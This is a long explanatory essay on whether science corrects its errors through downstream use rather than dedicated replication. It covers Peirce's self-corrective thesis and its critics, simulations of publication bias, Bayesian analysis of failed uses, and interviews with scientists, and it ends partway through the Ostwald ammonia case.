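# Does Science Correct Itself Without Dedicated Replication?

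## What it means for science to correct itself

Science corrects itself when researchers discover that published claims are false and stop relying on them. Scientists commonly expect this to happen in the ordinary course of work. The Economist, in *Trouble at the lab* (2013), reported that academic scientists readily admit to getting things wrong but hold that the errors come out over time, as others try to take the work further. For example, a chemist who needs a published reaction to make a new compound soon learns whether the reaction works, without a separate study to check it.

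The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce was already claiming in 1898 that every sort of science corrects itself. In the twentieth century, the physical chemists Michael Polanyi and James Bryant Conant gave the idea a more practical form. According to *The Changing Temptations of Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, their theory was that scientists could depend on one another's results because normal research validated those results informally, through replication and application.

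Whether this is right affects how a good deal of research money should be spent. If later work exposes false claims anyway, a study done mainly to repeat an earlier one adds very little. Funders have tended to behave as if that were so. Helga Nowotny, then president of the European Research Council, told The Economist that proposals for replication studies "in all likelihood would be turned down", and an official at America's National Science Foundation said that its grant panels seldom ranked such work near the top. But if the expectation is wrong, false claims stay in circulation and people keep building on them, a worry that grows as AI systems produce results faster than anyone can read them.

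### Findings, errors and replications

In this report, a *finding* is a claim that researchers present as established. It is distinct from the paper that reports it, since one paper may report several findings, only some of which are false.

Findings can be wrong because of honest mistakes, bias or fraud. In one case of honest error, a 2010 paper in *Science* linked certain genetic variants to long life, but other geneticists noticed at once that the team had treated the samples from centenarians differently from those of the younger control group. Bias led various physics laboratories in the mid-2000s to find evidence of "pentaquarks", particles made of five quarks. The analysts knew too much about where their data came from, and the evidence disappeared once physicists looked with proper blinding. The social psychologist Diederik Stapel committed fraud and has 58 retracted papers. Slate's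 *Is Science Broken?* (2017) discusses his case.

Chance is a less obvious cause of false findings, because it produces them even when nobody has done anything wrong. In an example from The Economist, researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. With a statistical power of 0.8, their studies detect 80% of real effects, so they find 80 of the true hypotheses. The usual significance threshold also lets through 5% of the 900 false ones, or 45. So 45 of the 125 positive results, or 36%, are false. If the power is 0.4, which The Economist considers realistic for many fields, 45 of the 85 positive results are false, which is more than half.

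To *replicate* a finding is to test it again. A *direct replication* repeats the study with the same method, and a *conceptual replication* tests the same claim with a different one. In a well-known 1998 experiment, people who had thought about a professor scored higher on an intelligence test than people who had imagined a football hooligan. A direct replication would run the same procedure on new participants, while a conceptual one might have people read about scientists and then solve puzzles. Either is a *dedicated replication* if the researchers do it mainly to find out whether the earlier finding holds. *Downstream use* is later work that relies on the finding for another purpose, such as a company designing a drug around a protein that an academic laboratory has tied to a disease. The everyday claim is about downstream use, which is easy to forget because people on both sides of the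 dispute often use "self-correction" to mean any way an error comes to light.

### Three senses of "corrected"

The word "corrected" is also ambiguous. It may mean that someone has detected the error, that researchers have stopped believing the claim, or that the published record has changed, for instance through a retraction. These can happen years apart. Alberts, Cicerone and colleagues (2015) compare two cases in *Self-correction in science at work*. Attempts to replicate Andrew Wakefield's 1998 study, which alleged a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, quickly discredited it, yet *The Lancet* took 12 years to retract the article. *Nature* published Haruko Obokata's stem cell papers in January 2014 and, after critics flagged problems, had retracted them by July.

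Researchers can also stop believing a finding without leaving any trace in the published record. Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021), in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, studied researchers who had lost confidence in their own findings. Social Science Space (2021) reported that such losses seem to be frequent but that researchers rarely make them public. More than half of the respondents did not feel sure enough of the substance to act, and almost half thought disclosure unnecessary because the finding had attracted little attention. Many worried about their coauthors' feelings or did not know where to publish a disclosure. The Economist describes something similar within whole fields, where specialists warn one another off a bad paper that outsiders still see as part of the canon.

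Only the second sense matters for the argument about use, because later work is protected when the people who would have relied on a false finding no longer do. A retraction may help, but not if nobody notices it, and a field can drop a claim without one.

### The argument from use

The everyday claim that science corrects itself means that using a false finding in later work will lead to its correction, even if no one sets out to check it. Six things have to be true for that to happen.

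1. Somebody builds on the finding (*coverage*). A wrong measurement in a paper that no later researcher uses just stays there.
2. The use is likelier to fail if the finding is false than if it is true (*sensitivity*). A psychologist who cites a false result only to motivate a new survey will collect the same answers either way.
3. The user traces the failure to the finding (*attribution*). A doctoral student who cannot get a published protocol to work may conclude that she is bad at it.
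4. The failure becomes known beyond the group that met it (*publicity*). A company may drop the project and file the data.
5. Other researchers stop relying on the finding (*uptake*). They may prefer to believe that the critics lacked the right technique.
6. All of this happens before much further work or harm rests on the error (*speed*). Doctors may have been prescribing a useless treatment for a decade by the time the news arrives.

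The comparison in the second condition matters because, if nine in ten drug projects fail whether or not the finding behind them is true, one more failure is very little evidence against that finding. Attributing a failure to the original finding is also harder than it looks. The sociologist Harry Collins points out that every experiment involves "tacit knowledge", craft skills that people pass on by example and cannot fully write down, so a failed repetition may mean only that the people repeating the experiment lacked the skill. Attribution is even harder for someone using the finding for another purpose, because they have deliberately changed other things, any of which could have caused the failure.

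The conditions form a chain, and so their probabilities multiply. Suppose that each of the first five holds 80% of the time, independently of the others, where for sensitivity the figure is the chance that a use fails when the finding is false. Then the share of errors that use corrects is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

or about a third. If correction also comes in time in 80% of those cases, the share falls to about a quarter. For use to correct nine errors in ten, leaving speed aside, each of the five conditions would have to hold about 98% of the time.

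These numbers are illustrative, not an estimate, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that the conditions are independent. Prominent findings probably attract both more users and more gossip about failures. If so, the conditions tend to hold together, and the share of errors that use corrects rises. If the conditions always held or failed together, that share would be 80%. If every error failed exactly one condition, use would correct none of them, even though each condition would still hold 80% of the time.

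A better reply in defense of self-correction is that a finding may have many users. On the same figures, a single use of a false finding leads to correction 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Five independent uses raise this to 93%, and raise the share of all errors that are corrected, including those in findings without users, to 74%. This suggests that the argument from use is strongest for findings that many people depend on. But that share cannot exceed 80%, however many uses there are, because in this example one false finding in five has no users. The uses are also not independent if the users share the original mistake, which is why the agreement among several laboratories that saw pentaquarks was weak evidence.

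### Defenders and doubters

Much of the recent dispute goes back to The Economist's article, whose headline charged that science is not self-correcting "to an alarming degree". Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who directs the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, told Penn Today that the headline shocked her. She organised a retreat with the US National Academy of Sciences, which led to an article she wrote with Alberts and other colleagues. Its central claim is that scientists detecting and addressing flaws is "evidence of success, not failure", because it shows that the protective mechanisms are working.

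Alberts and colleagues concede less to the everyday claim than one might think. They cite Karl Popper's remark that scientists correct errors "fairly often, in time", which is not a guarantee. They want universities to reward people for publishing well rather than often, and companies to publish their failed attempts to reproduce academic results. They accept that consequential flawed findings might linger where an institution is unwilling or unable to investigate. Most tellingly, they count dedicated replication among the signs that science is mending itself, listing a scheme through which life scientists can pay an independent laboratory to validate their work and a journal section for replications. They defend self-correction as something scientists do, partly through deliberate checking, so they don't support the view that such checking is a waste.

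Jamieson took the case further in a 2018 essay in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which criticised news stories that call science "broken" or "in crisis". According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Crisis or self-correction* (2018), she argued that such stories generalise too far even in psychology and cancer research, where large projects had documented failures to replicate. She also criticised a much-quoted 2016 survey in *Nature*, whose respondents had answered an email or an advertisement and whose wording, she thought, primed them to report a crisis. She told Penn Today that cancer research had produced some of its breakthroughs during the years of the crisis headlines. This is a fair point against the word "broken", because a field can contain many false findings and still produce true and important ones.

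But it does not show that the false ones get corrected. Slate replied that defenders of this kind resemble a driver who sees smoke pouring from the engine and concludes that the car must be running well, since otherwise nobody would have seen the smoke. A list of errors that scientists have caught does not show what fraction they catch. Slate also noted that whistleblowers exposed Stapel, after years in which no colleague's research had done so. Other famous cases fit the everyday claim no better. Replication attempts discredited Wakefield's study, and a graduate student found the errors in Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff's paper on growth and austerity by trying to replicate it. These cases are limited evidence, though, because scandals make the news and a laboratory's failed attempt to use a finding does not.

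A bolder defence is that science progresses even without correcting its errors. Jared Horvath, then a doctoral student in neuroscience, argued in Scientific American's *The Replication Myth* that irreproducible results have always been normal. In his example, Marin Mersenne could not match the precision of Galileo's rolling-ball experiment and suspected him of inventing it, but physics advanced anyway because researchers take what is useful from imperfect work. The psychologist Richard Shiffrin, another of Alberts's coauthors, made a similar argument to a National Academies committee in *Perspectives on Scientific Progress and Irreproducibility* (2018), saying that replication should not be a central goal for science. If they are right, dedicated replication may be poor value even though many errors survive. This argument differs from the one about use and needs its own evidence.

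*Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting* (Ioannidis, 2012) had already called the appeal to progress "very weak". John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist at Stanford, observed that working aeroplanes and faster computers do not show what proportion of findings are false. If true results accumulate but false ones accumulate faster, the literature becomes less credible even as technology improves. He also denied that credibility must rise with time. Phrenologists, who read character from bumps on the skull, accumulated wrong evidence for much of the nineteenth century.

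Ioannidis's main evidence is a rough census of psychology findings. It starts with Harold Pashler and Christine Harris's estimate that 56% of the field's positive findings are false. The calculation is the same as The Economist's, with one hypothesis in ten true and a power of 0.35, so 1,000 hypotheses yield 35 true positives and 45 false ones. Ioannidis then assumed that researchers had tried to replicate about 4% of findings, which he considered generous.

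| The finding is | Replication gave the right answer | Replication gave the wrong answer | No replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | at most 1% | far below 1% | 43% |
| false | at most 1% | 2% | 53% |

On these figures, replication has corrected at most one finding in a hundred, and 53% of all findings are what Ioannidis calls "unchallenged fallacies". He wrote that this share could easily be anywhere from 30% to 95%, depending on the assumptions.

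That number is rough, but the bigger problem for this question is that the last column is based on a search of psychology journals for papers that call themselves replications. A finding that twenty laboratories had used successfully as a step in other experiments would still be counted in that column if none of them had described its work as a replication. Ioannidis therefore shows that dedicated checking was very rare in psychology, but he mostly assumes that nothing else was checking findings. The two sides disagree about whether downstream use fills that gap.

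The psychologists Simine Vazire and Alex Holcombe put the burden of proof on those who call science self-correcting. In a talk, *Towards a more self-correcting science*, Vazire asked what evidence there is that scientists prioritize correction, given how many false positives the top journals publish. Slides on the lessons of psychology, hosted by the National Academies, cite the pair's 2022 article for the view that open data and methods are not enough without "organized skepticism", meaning people who look for faults. Holcombe has complained that journals are less interested in corrections than in new results, and that in some subfields almost all new work appears in a few journals belonging to one professional society, whose senior gatekeepers can suppress a correction with impunity. The statistician Andrew Gelman quoted and largely endorsed this complaint on his blog (Gelman 2014). Both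 problems are failures of publicity, one of the six conditions, and they would block a correction whether a downstream user or a replicator had found the error.

The biostatistician Jeff Leek objected that retractions were rising, and that a research system which allows little failure will never discover anything interesting. Gelman replied that nobody was proposing to forbid speculative work, only to make criticism easier to publish. He conceded that he and Holcombe were arguing mostly from anecdote. A reader of the blog suggested that editors who believe science corrects itself have a reason to reject corrections, because they can assume that any real error would already have been corrected.

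## Peirce's claim that inquiry corrects itself in the long run

Peirce, a logician who also worked as a scientist for nearly thirty years, gave the idea its best-known philosophical form. Philosophers call it the *self-corrective thesis*, which holds that scientific method replaces error with truth in the long run if researchers keep applying it. The thesis is about method in general, not downstream use, so it could be true even if the everyday claim were false. But it is the most serious attempt to explain why errors in science should be corrected at all.

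### Convergence, weak and strong

Peirce wanted to justify *induction*, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Someone who draws a handful of berries from a bag and finds that a tenth of them are female will infer that about a tenth of the whole bag is female. The handful does not guarantee this, but Peirce argued in the manuscript of his seventh Lowell Lecture, *MS 473-474* (1903), that it need not, because if the ratio is wrong, further handfuls will correct it. Any single conclusion may be false, but it is justified because it comes from a method which, "if steadily persisted in", leads to the truth or makes successive conclusions converge on it. In a later draft, *MS 841* (1908), he still held that enough persistence would reduce the error below any level chosen in advance.

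Early on, Peirce expected inquiry to correct itself because he thought errors cancel out. In an 1866 lecture, reproduced in Inquiry Into Inquiry's *information comprehension x extension selection 6* (2016), he said that opposing false conclusions neutralise one another, while the slight tendency towards truth always points the same way and so accumulates. Three years later, in *Grounds of Validity of the Laws of Logic*, he compared a reasoner to an insurance company, which does not know what will happen to any one policyholder but is safe over many policies.

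Sampling theory supports only a weak form of Peirce's thesis, that repeated random sampling brings an estimate of a proportion closer to the true value. This is a mathematical fact, and the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws. If the true proportion is 10%, an estimate from 100 draws is typically off by 3 percentage points, and one from 10,000 draws by 0.3. The strong form of the thesis is that scientists discover their false theories and replace them with truer ones. Sampling theorems don't cover this, because a theory of combustion, for example, is not a proportion that can be estimated by drawing samples.

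In his eighth Lowell Lecture, *MS 475-476* (1903), Peirce recalled that twenty years earlier he had reduced the conclusion of inductive reasoning to "the approximate evaluation of a ratio". His 1898 claim that inquiry corrects itself was broader. It covered inquiry "of every type", a phrase quoted in Bakalis's dissertation, *Philosophical and Historical Dimensions of Charles S. Peirce's Self-Corrective Thesis (SCT)* (2010).

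### Laudan's objection

The philosopher Larry Laudan thought that Peirce had kept the grand claim and proved only the small one. The argument of Laudan (1981), in *Peirce and the trivialization of the self-corrective thesis*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Earlier writers held that scientific method both exposes false theories and supplies truer ones.
2. Peirce claimed this for science as a whole, but his arguments show only that estimates of a proportion converge.
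3. Refuting a theory does not supply a better one, so the strong form does not follow from the weak one.
4. Therefore Peirce did not justify the thesis that he had inherited.

One of the earlier writers, the eighteenth-century physician David Hartley, compared science to the rule of false position in arithmetic. To solve x + x/4 = 15 by this rule, one can guess that x is 4. That gives 5, a third of 15, so the answer is three times the guess, or 12. The rule uses a wrong guess to calculate the right answer, but scientists can rarely work out the right theory from the way a wrong one failed. For example, an experiment may show that a drug does not act on the protein its designers had in mind without showing what it does act on.

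Bakalis answers that from 1903 Peirce no longer relied on induction alone. New theories come from *abduction*, the forming of hypotheses to explain surprising facts, and inquiry corrects itself only when people combine this with deduction and testing. Bakalis's example is the replacement of phlogiston by oxygen in eighteenth-century chemistry, where Lavoisier went through a series of hypotheses before other chemists accepted his theory. The example shows that scientists sometimes find the better theory, which nobody denies, but one success cannot refute Laudan's point that no method guarantees it.

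The objection weakens the everyday claim less than it weakens Peirce's. Researchers can stop relying on a false finding without having a replacement, so the argument from use requires only the part of the strong form about exposing errors.

Even the weak form has problems. In the 1930s, the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach based it on a single rule, now known as the *straight rule*, which is to assume that the long-run frequency is within a small margin of the frequency observed so far. He did not claim to know that a stable long-run frequency exists. If one does, the rule's estimates must eventually come as close to it as anyone likes and stay there, because that is what it means for a frequency to have a limit. No rule could find a stable frequency if none exists.

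But countless other rules pass the same test. Suppose someone always adds 5,000 imaginary draws, 4,500 of them female, to the real ones. After 1,000 real draws with 100 females, the straight rule gives 10% and the padded rule gives 77%. After a million real draws with 100,000 females, the padded rule gives 10.4%, and it too converges on 10%. With enough padding, a rule can give almost any answer after any particular number of draws and still converge, so a researcher cannot use convergence to decide which number to believe today. Reichenbach knew this and preferred the straight rule for its simplicity, but simplicity is no reason to think the rule more accurate.

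### Mayo's reply

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, thinks Peirce's critics have misunderstood what he meant by the long run. Mayo (2005), in *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis*, defends the thesis as a claim about tests. She takes the long run to mean how often the same procedure, with the same sample size, would mislead if someone repeated it many times. The usual reading is that the estimate improves as the sample grows without limit. If ten weighings by well-calibrated methods all show no weight gain, that is already good evidence of no gain, because ten such weighings would rarely all miss a real one.

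Self-correction then means *severe testing*. A hypothesis passes a severe test if the data fit it and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit had the hypothesis been false. This is a demanding version of the sensitivity condition in the argument from use.

Peirce graded inductions in a similar way. He called the weakest the "pooh-pooh argument", which is to keep believing a claim because nobody has found evidence against it. At best, a false claim believed on this basis would fail eventually, and in Mayo's phrase it may do so "with a bang". Peirce did not condemn such reasoning, but he did not count it as scientific induction. Testing a theory's predictions is better because, as he said in the seventh Lowell Lecture, someone who does it constantly gets early warning that the theory may break down.

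Much everyday confidence in published findings looks like the pooh-pooh argument. In *§3. Pragmatism*, from his 1903 lectures, Peirce attributed a similar argument to most scientists of his day, that one may hold a theory so long as experiment must "some day" detect any falsity in it. But years without complaint are evidence for a finding only if someone would probably have noticed and spoken up had it been false.

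Mayo also points out that Peirce's method requires approximately random sampling and *predesignation*, his term for fixing the hypothesis before looking at the data. In her example, researchers compare women who take hormone replacement therapy with women who do not on 20 factors, such as memory, and then test only the factor with the most impressive difference. Each test alone has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the factors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Choosing the hypothesis after seeing the data breaks Peirce's rule, so his claim about long-run self-correction does not apply to this research.

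Peirce even expected induction to correct its own data. He observed that someone who compiles a mortality table from the census soon finds far more men aged 21 than aged 20, because those slightly too young have claimed to be 21. A statistician can estimate how many did so and adjust the figures. As a further safeguard, Peirce recommended sampling again by a different method, which would probably err "in a different way" (quoted in Mayo). If the two results agree, they are probably near the truth.

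This makes the thesis much easier to defend, but also narrower. Mayo concludes that justifying it means showing that severe tests exist and that people can reliably learn from error by using them. Whether scientists use such tests and whether journals publish the results are separate questions.

### When a community filters its evidence

In *Can the Behavioral Sciences Self-Correct?* (2016), the philosopher Felipe Romero took the mechanism of self-correction to be replication followed by *meta-analysis*, the statistical pooling of results from many studies. He simulated scientific communities that practise both and looked at three social conditions: the resources available for experiments, the experimenters' biases and the norms of publication. The same statistical methods converged on the right answer in some communities but not in others.

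Romero and Sprenger (2020) reused the model in *Scientific self-correction* to compare two kinds of statistics. A computer generates data for two groups, such as treated and untreated patients, and measures the difference between their averages in standard deviations. It repeats the experiment many times, and a running meta-analysis pools whatever the simulated researchers publish. This setting is about as favourable to self-correction as possible, since every study is an exact direct replication. Romero and Sprenger argue that if the pooled estimate goes wrong even here, broader claims about science correcting itself are highly implausible.

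They varied four things, which gives 16 combinations:

- The true effect is either 0.41, a typical size in behavioural research, or zero.
- Each group has either 156 people, enough for a power of 95% if the effect is real, or 36, which gives only 40%.
- Researchers either publish effects in both directions or withhold the negative ones.
- They either publish inconclusive results or withhold them.

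Researchers who use ordinary significance tests treat a result as inconclusive if it is not statistically significant. The alternative is the *Bayes factor*, which measures how much more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under the other. Researchers who use it withhold a result only if neither hypothesis makes the data at least three times as likely as the other does.

When the simulated researchers publish inconclusive results, the pooled estimate is accurate if the effect is real, even with small groups. If there is no effect, it is wrong only when they withhold negative results. But when they withhold inconclusive results, the estimates can be far off after 25 published experiments.

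| True effect | People per group | Negative effects | Estimate with significance tests | Estimate with Bayes factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 36 | published | 0.65 | almost right |
| 0.41 | 36 | withheld | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 156 | withheld | 0.25 | slightly too high |
| 0 | 36 | withheld | 0.55 | slightly too high |

By convention, 0.5 is a medium-sized effect, so in the last row 25 published replications of nothing add up to a respectable finding.

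The figures for a true effect of zero follow from simple arithmetic. Express each result as a z score, the number of standard errors by which it exceeds zero, where a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in one study. Suppose that researchers publish only results with z above 1.96. Chance alone puts 2.5% of studies above that line, so 1,000 studies lead to about 25 publications. The average z score among them is the height of the normal curve at the cutoff divided by the area beyond it:

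0.0584 / 0.0250 ≈ 2.34.

If researchers run 40,000 studies, they publish about 1,000, and the average is still 2.34. A reader who pools the publications in the usual way becomes more confident in a false estimate as papers accumulate, because the 95% confidence interval narrows from 1.95–2.73 with 25 papers to 2.28–2.40 with 1,000.

With 36 people per group, the standard error is about 0.236 standard deviations, so the bias is 2.34 × 0.236 ≈ 0.55, as in the simulation. Running more studies of the same size would not reduce this bias, but running larger ones would. With 3,600 people per group, it would be only 0.055.

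Peirce's early argument fails here because the errors that he expected to cancel all point the same way. When the simulated researchers publish significant results in both directions, the errors do cancel on average, although the estimate is then very unstable. His safeguard of sampling by a different method does not help either if every study, whatever its method, has to pass through the same filter. (How such filtering spreads false claims through real literatures is a further matter.)

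The filter does not have to disappear, though. Romero and Sprenger found that once researchers publish 20% to 30% of their non-significant results, significance tests give estimates about as accurate as Bayes factors. The advantage of Bayes factors also depends on researchers publishing strong evidence that an effect is absent. Romero and Sprenger admit that researchers might treat such a study as a failure and not publish it, as when a trial shows that a drug does not work. In that case switching to Bayes factors would achieve little.

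### Correcting for the filter

Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman think Romero's picture of self-correction is misguided. In *Self-Correction in Science*, they argue that a community can correct itself if its members have a norm of seeking the truth and keep developing new ways to draw inferences and pool data. A community that learns about its own bias can stop averaging published results as if the bias did not exist.

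The arithmetic above suggests how that could work. If the true effect is zero, four in five of the published z scores lie between 1.96 and 2.58. If the effect were real and the studies had 80% power, only about a quarter would. When the effect is zero, then, results cluster just above 1.96, as the men in Peirce's census clustered at 21, and a statistician who looks at the whole distribution, not just the average, can see that something is wrong.

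Research on word priming, which tests whether exposure to certain words changes people's behaviour, shows both the promise and the difficulty of long-run self-correction. In 2016 Weingarten and colleagues pooled 352 effects from 133 studies. They found an average effect of about 0.33 to 0.35 and concluded that publication bias did not fully explain it. In 2022 Sotola reanalysed the same literature with a method based on the distribution of z scores, and estimated that only 5.9% of all studies run, published or not, had reached significance. Chance alone would produce 5%. According to Replication Index, a blog about the credibility of psychological research, Sotola's analysis shows that two decades of studies had failed to demonstrate the effect.

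Such corrections can also go too far. Another post on the blog, *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, criticises a different bias-correcting method for pulling estimates of real effects towards zero. These methods all rest on assumptions, such as which studies are missing or how large effects tend to be, and the published results alone may not show which assumptions are right. Bruner and Holman show that a community can eventually overcome a biased record, but in their version this depends on people who look for faults in the record, which goes beyond ordinary research.

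### How long, and who does the testing

Peirce never said how long the long run is. Statisticians can calculate how quickly random sampling should improve an estimate of a proportion, but nobody can calculate how quickly a false theory will be corrected, so one could last for centuries without contradicting his thesis. One of his own examples was an error in Euclid's *Elements* that nobody discovered until non-Euclidean geometry was developed, about two thousand years later. He thought experimental science corrected itself faster than mathematics, but he did not say how much faster.

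Peirce also knew that inquiry might end before it corrected its errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* explains that he thought a community could attain the truth although no individual could. Yet he conceded in 1869 that there was not "a scintilla of evidence" that intelligent life would never be wiped out, and that inquirers could only hope. He pointed out a similar limit to his insurance comparison, since a company that takes on one risk larger than all its others combined has no security. A patient whose treatment depends on one false finding is in much the same position, because that patient is not helped if errors balance out over the whole of science.

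The thesis also leaves open who does the testing. Peirce wrote about the economy of research, meaning which questions deserve limited time and money, but he did not assign anyone the job of persisting in a method. In the simulations, researchers do only dedicated replication, running the same experiment over and over. Judging by Ioannidis's census of psychology, real researchers seldom do any. *The Social Epistemology of Scientific Self-Correction* (Romero, 2016) therefore ends with a theory of how a community should divide the labour of replication. So the clearest demonstrations that science can converge on the truth rely on dedicated replication, which the everyday claim treats as unnecessary. Downstream use can take its place only if at least some of the people who build on a finding test it without meaning to.

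## When building on a finding tests it

An *implicit test* is a use of a finding that meets the sensitivity condition, meaning it is more likely to fail if the finding is false than if it is true. Suppose a paper links a gene to obesity, and a biologist breeds mice without the gene because she needs slimmer animals. When she weighs them, she gets evidence about whether the finding is true.

Even a successful application can leave a false explanation untested. Allchin's *To Err is Science* describes how Christiaan Eijkman linked the disease beriberi to a diet of polished white rice in the 1890s. Eijkman believed that a bacterium caused the disease and that the coating of unpolished rice contained an antitoxin. Institutions that changed their rice saw less beriberi, as he predicted. But they would have seen the same improvement if the coating contained an essential nutrient, which it does (vitamin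 B1). Changing the rice tested Eijkman's advice, which was good, but not his theory. His successor, Gerrit Grijns, tested the theory by showing that people could get beriberi from diets of tapioca root or sago, and that a local bean cured it.

### What one failure shows

The strength of an implicit test depends on how far apart the two chances of failure are. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. If *p* is how probable the finding seemed beforehand, *t* is the chance that the use fails if the finding is true, and *f* is the chance that it fails if the finding is false, then after a failure the probability that the finding is true is

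*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose that a laboratory gives a finding a 50% chance of being true, and that a project based on it would fail 90% of the time if it were false. If the technique is so difficult that the project would fail 60% of the time anyway, one failure lowers the laboratory's belief only to

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.40.

With a routine technique that fails 10% of the time on a true finding, the same failure lowers belief to 10%.

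| Chance of failure if the finding is true | Belief after one failure | Belief after one success | Failures in a row that bring belief below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 90% | 2 |
| 60% | 40% | 80% | 8 |
| 85% | 49% | 60% | 52 |
| 90% | 50% | 50% | no number is enough |

With the difficult technique, each failure multiplies the odds that the finding is true by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. If the failures are independent, seven of them lower the probability that it is true to 5.5%, and eight lower it to just under 4%. But eight different laboratories may well have had one failure each. Each laboratory would then put the probability at 40%, which is too high to justify accusing anyone. Nobody learns that the finding is almost certainly false unless the laboratories tell one another about their failures, and drug companies, for instance, often don't.

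Eight failures is also a little optimistic, because one in ten uses of a false finding succeeds by luck in this example. A single success multiplies the odds that the finding is true by four, so with one success it takes eleven failures to bring belief below 5%.

Success with the difficult technique is stronger evidence than failure, since it raises belief in the finding from 50% to 80%. Building on findings may therefore be better at confirming true ones than at exposing false ones. But this holds only if false findings seldom produce successes, and some of the cases below show that they can easily do so.

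### Which part failed

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. Physicists derive a prediction from many assumptions, including some about their instruments, so if the prediction fails they know only that at least one of those assumptions is wrong. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient from symptoms that affect the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and examine each wheel.

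A figure like 60% might come from Duhem's bundle. Suppose a project depends on the finding and five other things, including a reagent, an instrument and a student's technique. If each of the five works 83% of the time, independently, the project fails about 60% of the time even though the finding is true. If each works 98% of the time, the project fails about 10% of the time. Researchers can therefore make their work a stronger test of the finding by checking the other parts separately, for example by first running the procedure on a sample with a known answer. This is closer to what the watchmaker does, but it takes time, and researchers who just want to get on with a project may not bother.

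Collins, the sociologist who stressed tacit knowledge, described a worse difficulty, which he called the *experimenters' regress*. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves, and other laboratories built detectors that found none. Physicists couldn't tell whether those detectors were any good without knowing whether there were waves for them to find, and they couldn't know that without a good detector. When people judge an experiment's competence by its result, a defender of the original claim can always reply that a failed repetition was a bad one.

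The regress can be escaped. The philosopher of physics Allan Franklin replied that Weber's critics had calibrated their detectors by feeding in artificial pulses, and that Weber's method of analysing the data was worse than theirs at picking up those pulses. Collins himself studied laboratories that tried to build a new kind of laser. They had great difficulty building it from published articles, but could easily tell whether they had succeeded because a working laser produces a powerful beam. So attribution is easier when the user has a sign of success that does not depend on believing the finding.

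### Repeating a study in order to use it

The philosopher David Hull gave one of the clearest arguments that scientists check what their own work depends on. In *Why Scientists Behave Scientifically* (1996), he wrote that scientists use each other's results "almost always without testing them", because testing everything first would make science far too slow. But if their own research starts to go wrong, they look for the cause, and whoever published the error is in trouble. Scientists get little credit for repeating someone's experiment but some credit for finding a mistake in it, especially in a fashionable field. Hull thought this arrangement worked because it did not require scientists to be exceptionally virtuous.

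Hull's argument depends on the claim that an error introduced into science is very likely to produce errors elsewhere, which he asserted without evidence. The claim is plausible in the case of a chemist who needs a reaction to work, but much less so for the institutions that followed Eijkman's advice.

For *Self-correction in science: The diagnostic and integrative motives for replication*, Peterson and Panofsky (2021) interviewed 60 members of the board that gives *Science* its first opinion on submitted papers. These scientists rarely repeated a study just to judge whether it was right, which Peterson and Panofsky call *diagnostic* replication. They often repeated parts of a study to acquire a result or technique for their own work, which Peterson and Panofsky call *integrative* replication. Someone doing this wants to get the result or technique to work, and will swap one reagent for another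 if that helps. A plant biologist said he took published work as true and repeated an experiment only when it became relevant to his own research.

This supports Hull's claim about how often scientists repeat the work they rely on, but whether they learn from a failed repeat varies by field. A condensed matter physicist said that if one group can do something, another should manage it within about six months, since everyone has the same equipment. If others could not, physicists would discard the result and wonder only whether the cause was incompetence or misbehaviour. A neuropathologist thought it naive to treat a failure that way, because experiments on complex systems can come out differently in different laboratories for reasons nobody knows. An immunologist pointed out that the fault may lie with his own postdoc. One medical researcher spent a postdoctoral job believing he was incompetent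 because a rival, who was making up his data, kept beating him to results.

The most useful figures come from an endocrinologist. About half of the findings his laboratory tried did not work well enough to pursue, but he guessed that only 10% or 20% would still fail if his team put all its effort into them. Suppose that 15% of the findings are false and that quick attempts to build on a false finding fail 90% of the time. For half of all quick attempts to fail, attempts on true findings must fail about 43% of the time. A finding that was 85% likely to be true before a failed attempt is then still 73% likely to be true after it, so the endocrinologist was right not to call such findings wrong.

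If a finding mattered enough, he had his laboratory try six or seven times. Seven independent failures would bring 85% down to about 3%. But attempts in one laboratory share its equipment and habits, so seven failures there are much weaker evidence than seven failures in seven different places.

He moved on after such failures without announcing them, and others did the same. A geophysicist said that unacceptable results die out because people stop referring to them. Peterson and Panofsky call this *organic* self-correction and contrast it with formal correction in the published literature. They note that it works less well in a global science, where many people who might use a finding are outside the private networks through which news of failures spreads.

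A parasitologist who distrusted a paper in his area repeated the study directly and got a different result. Publishing that result took two years, and the original paper was neither corrected nor retracted. He said he probably would not do it that way again.

These accounts come from senior scientists at wealthy institutions, who may have an interest in defending their habits. But they also admitted that bad papers stay in the record, which people trying to make their field look good would be unlikely to do.

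### Errors that came out quickly

An example from chemistry supports the everyday claim. Von Hippel, in *When Does Science Self-Correct*, describes how Wilhelm Ostwald, one of the most eminent chemists in Germany, announced in 1900 that he had made ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen. The process promised almost unlimited fertiliser, and he offered it to the chemical company BASF for a million marks. BASF asked a junior chemist, Carl Bosch, to try it, and he got a few drops of ammonia at best.

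Ostwald answered much as Collins would expect, complaining that BASF had entrusted the task to an inexperienced know-nothing. But Bosch had traced the drops to the iron catalyst, which sometimes contained a little iron nitride that supplied the nitrogen. Ostwald came to BASF and could not make the process work either, so he withdrew his patent application.

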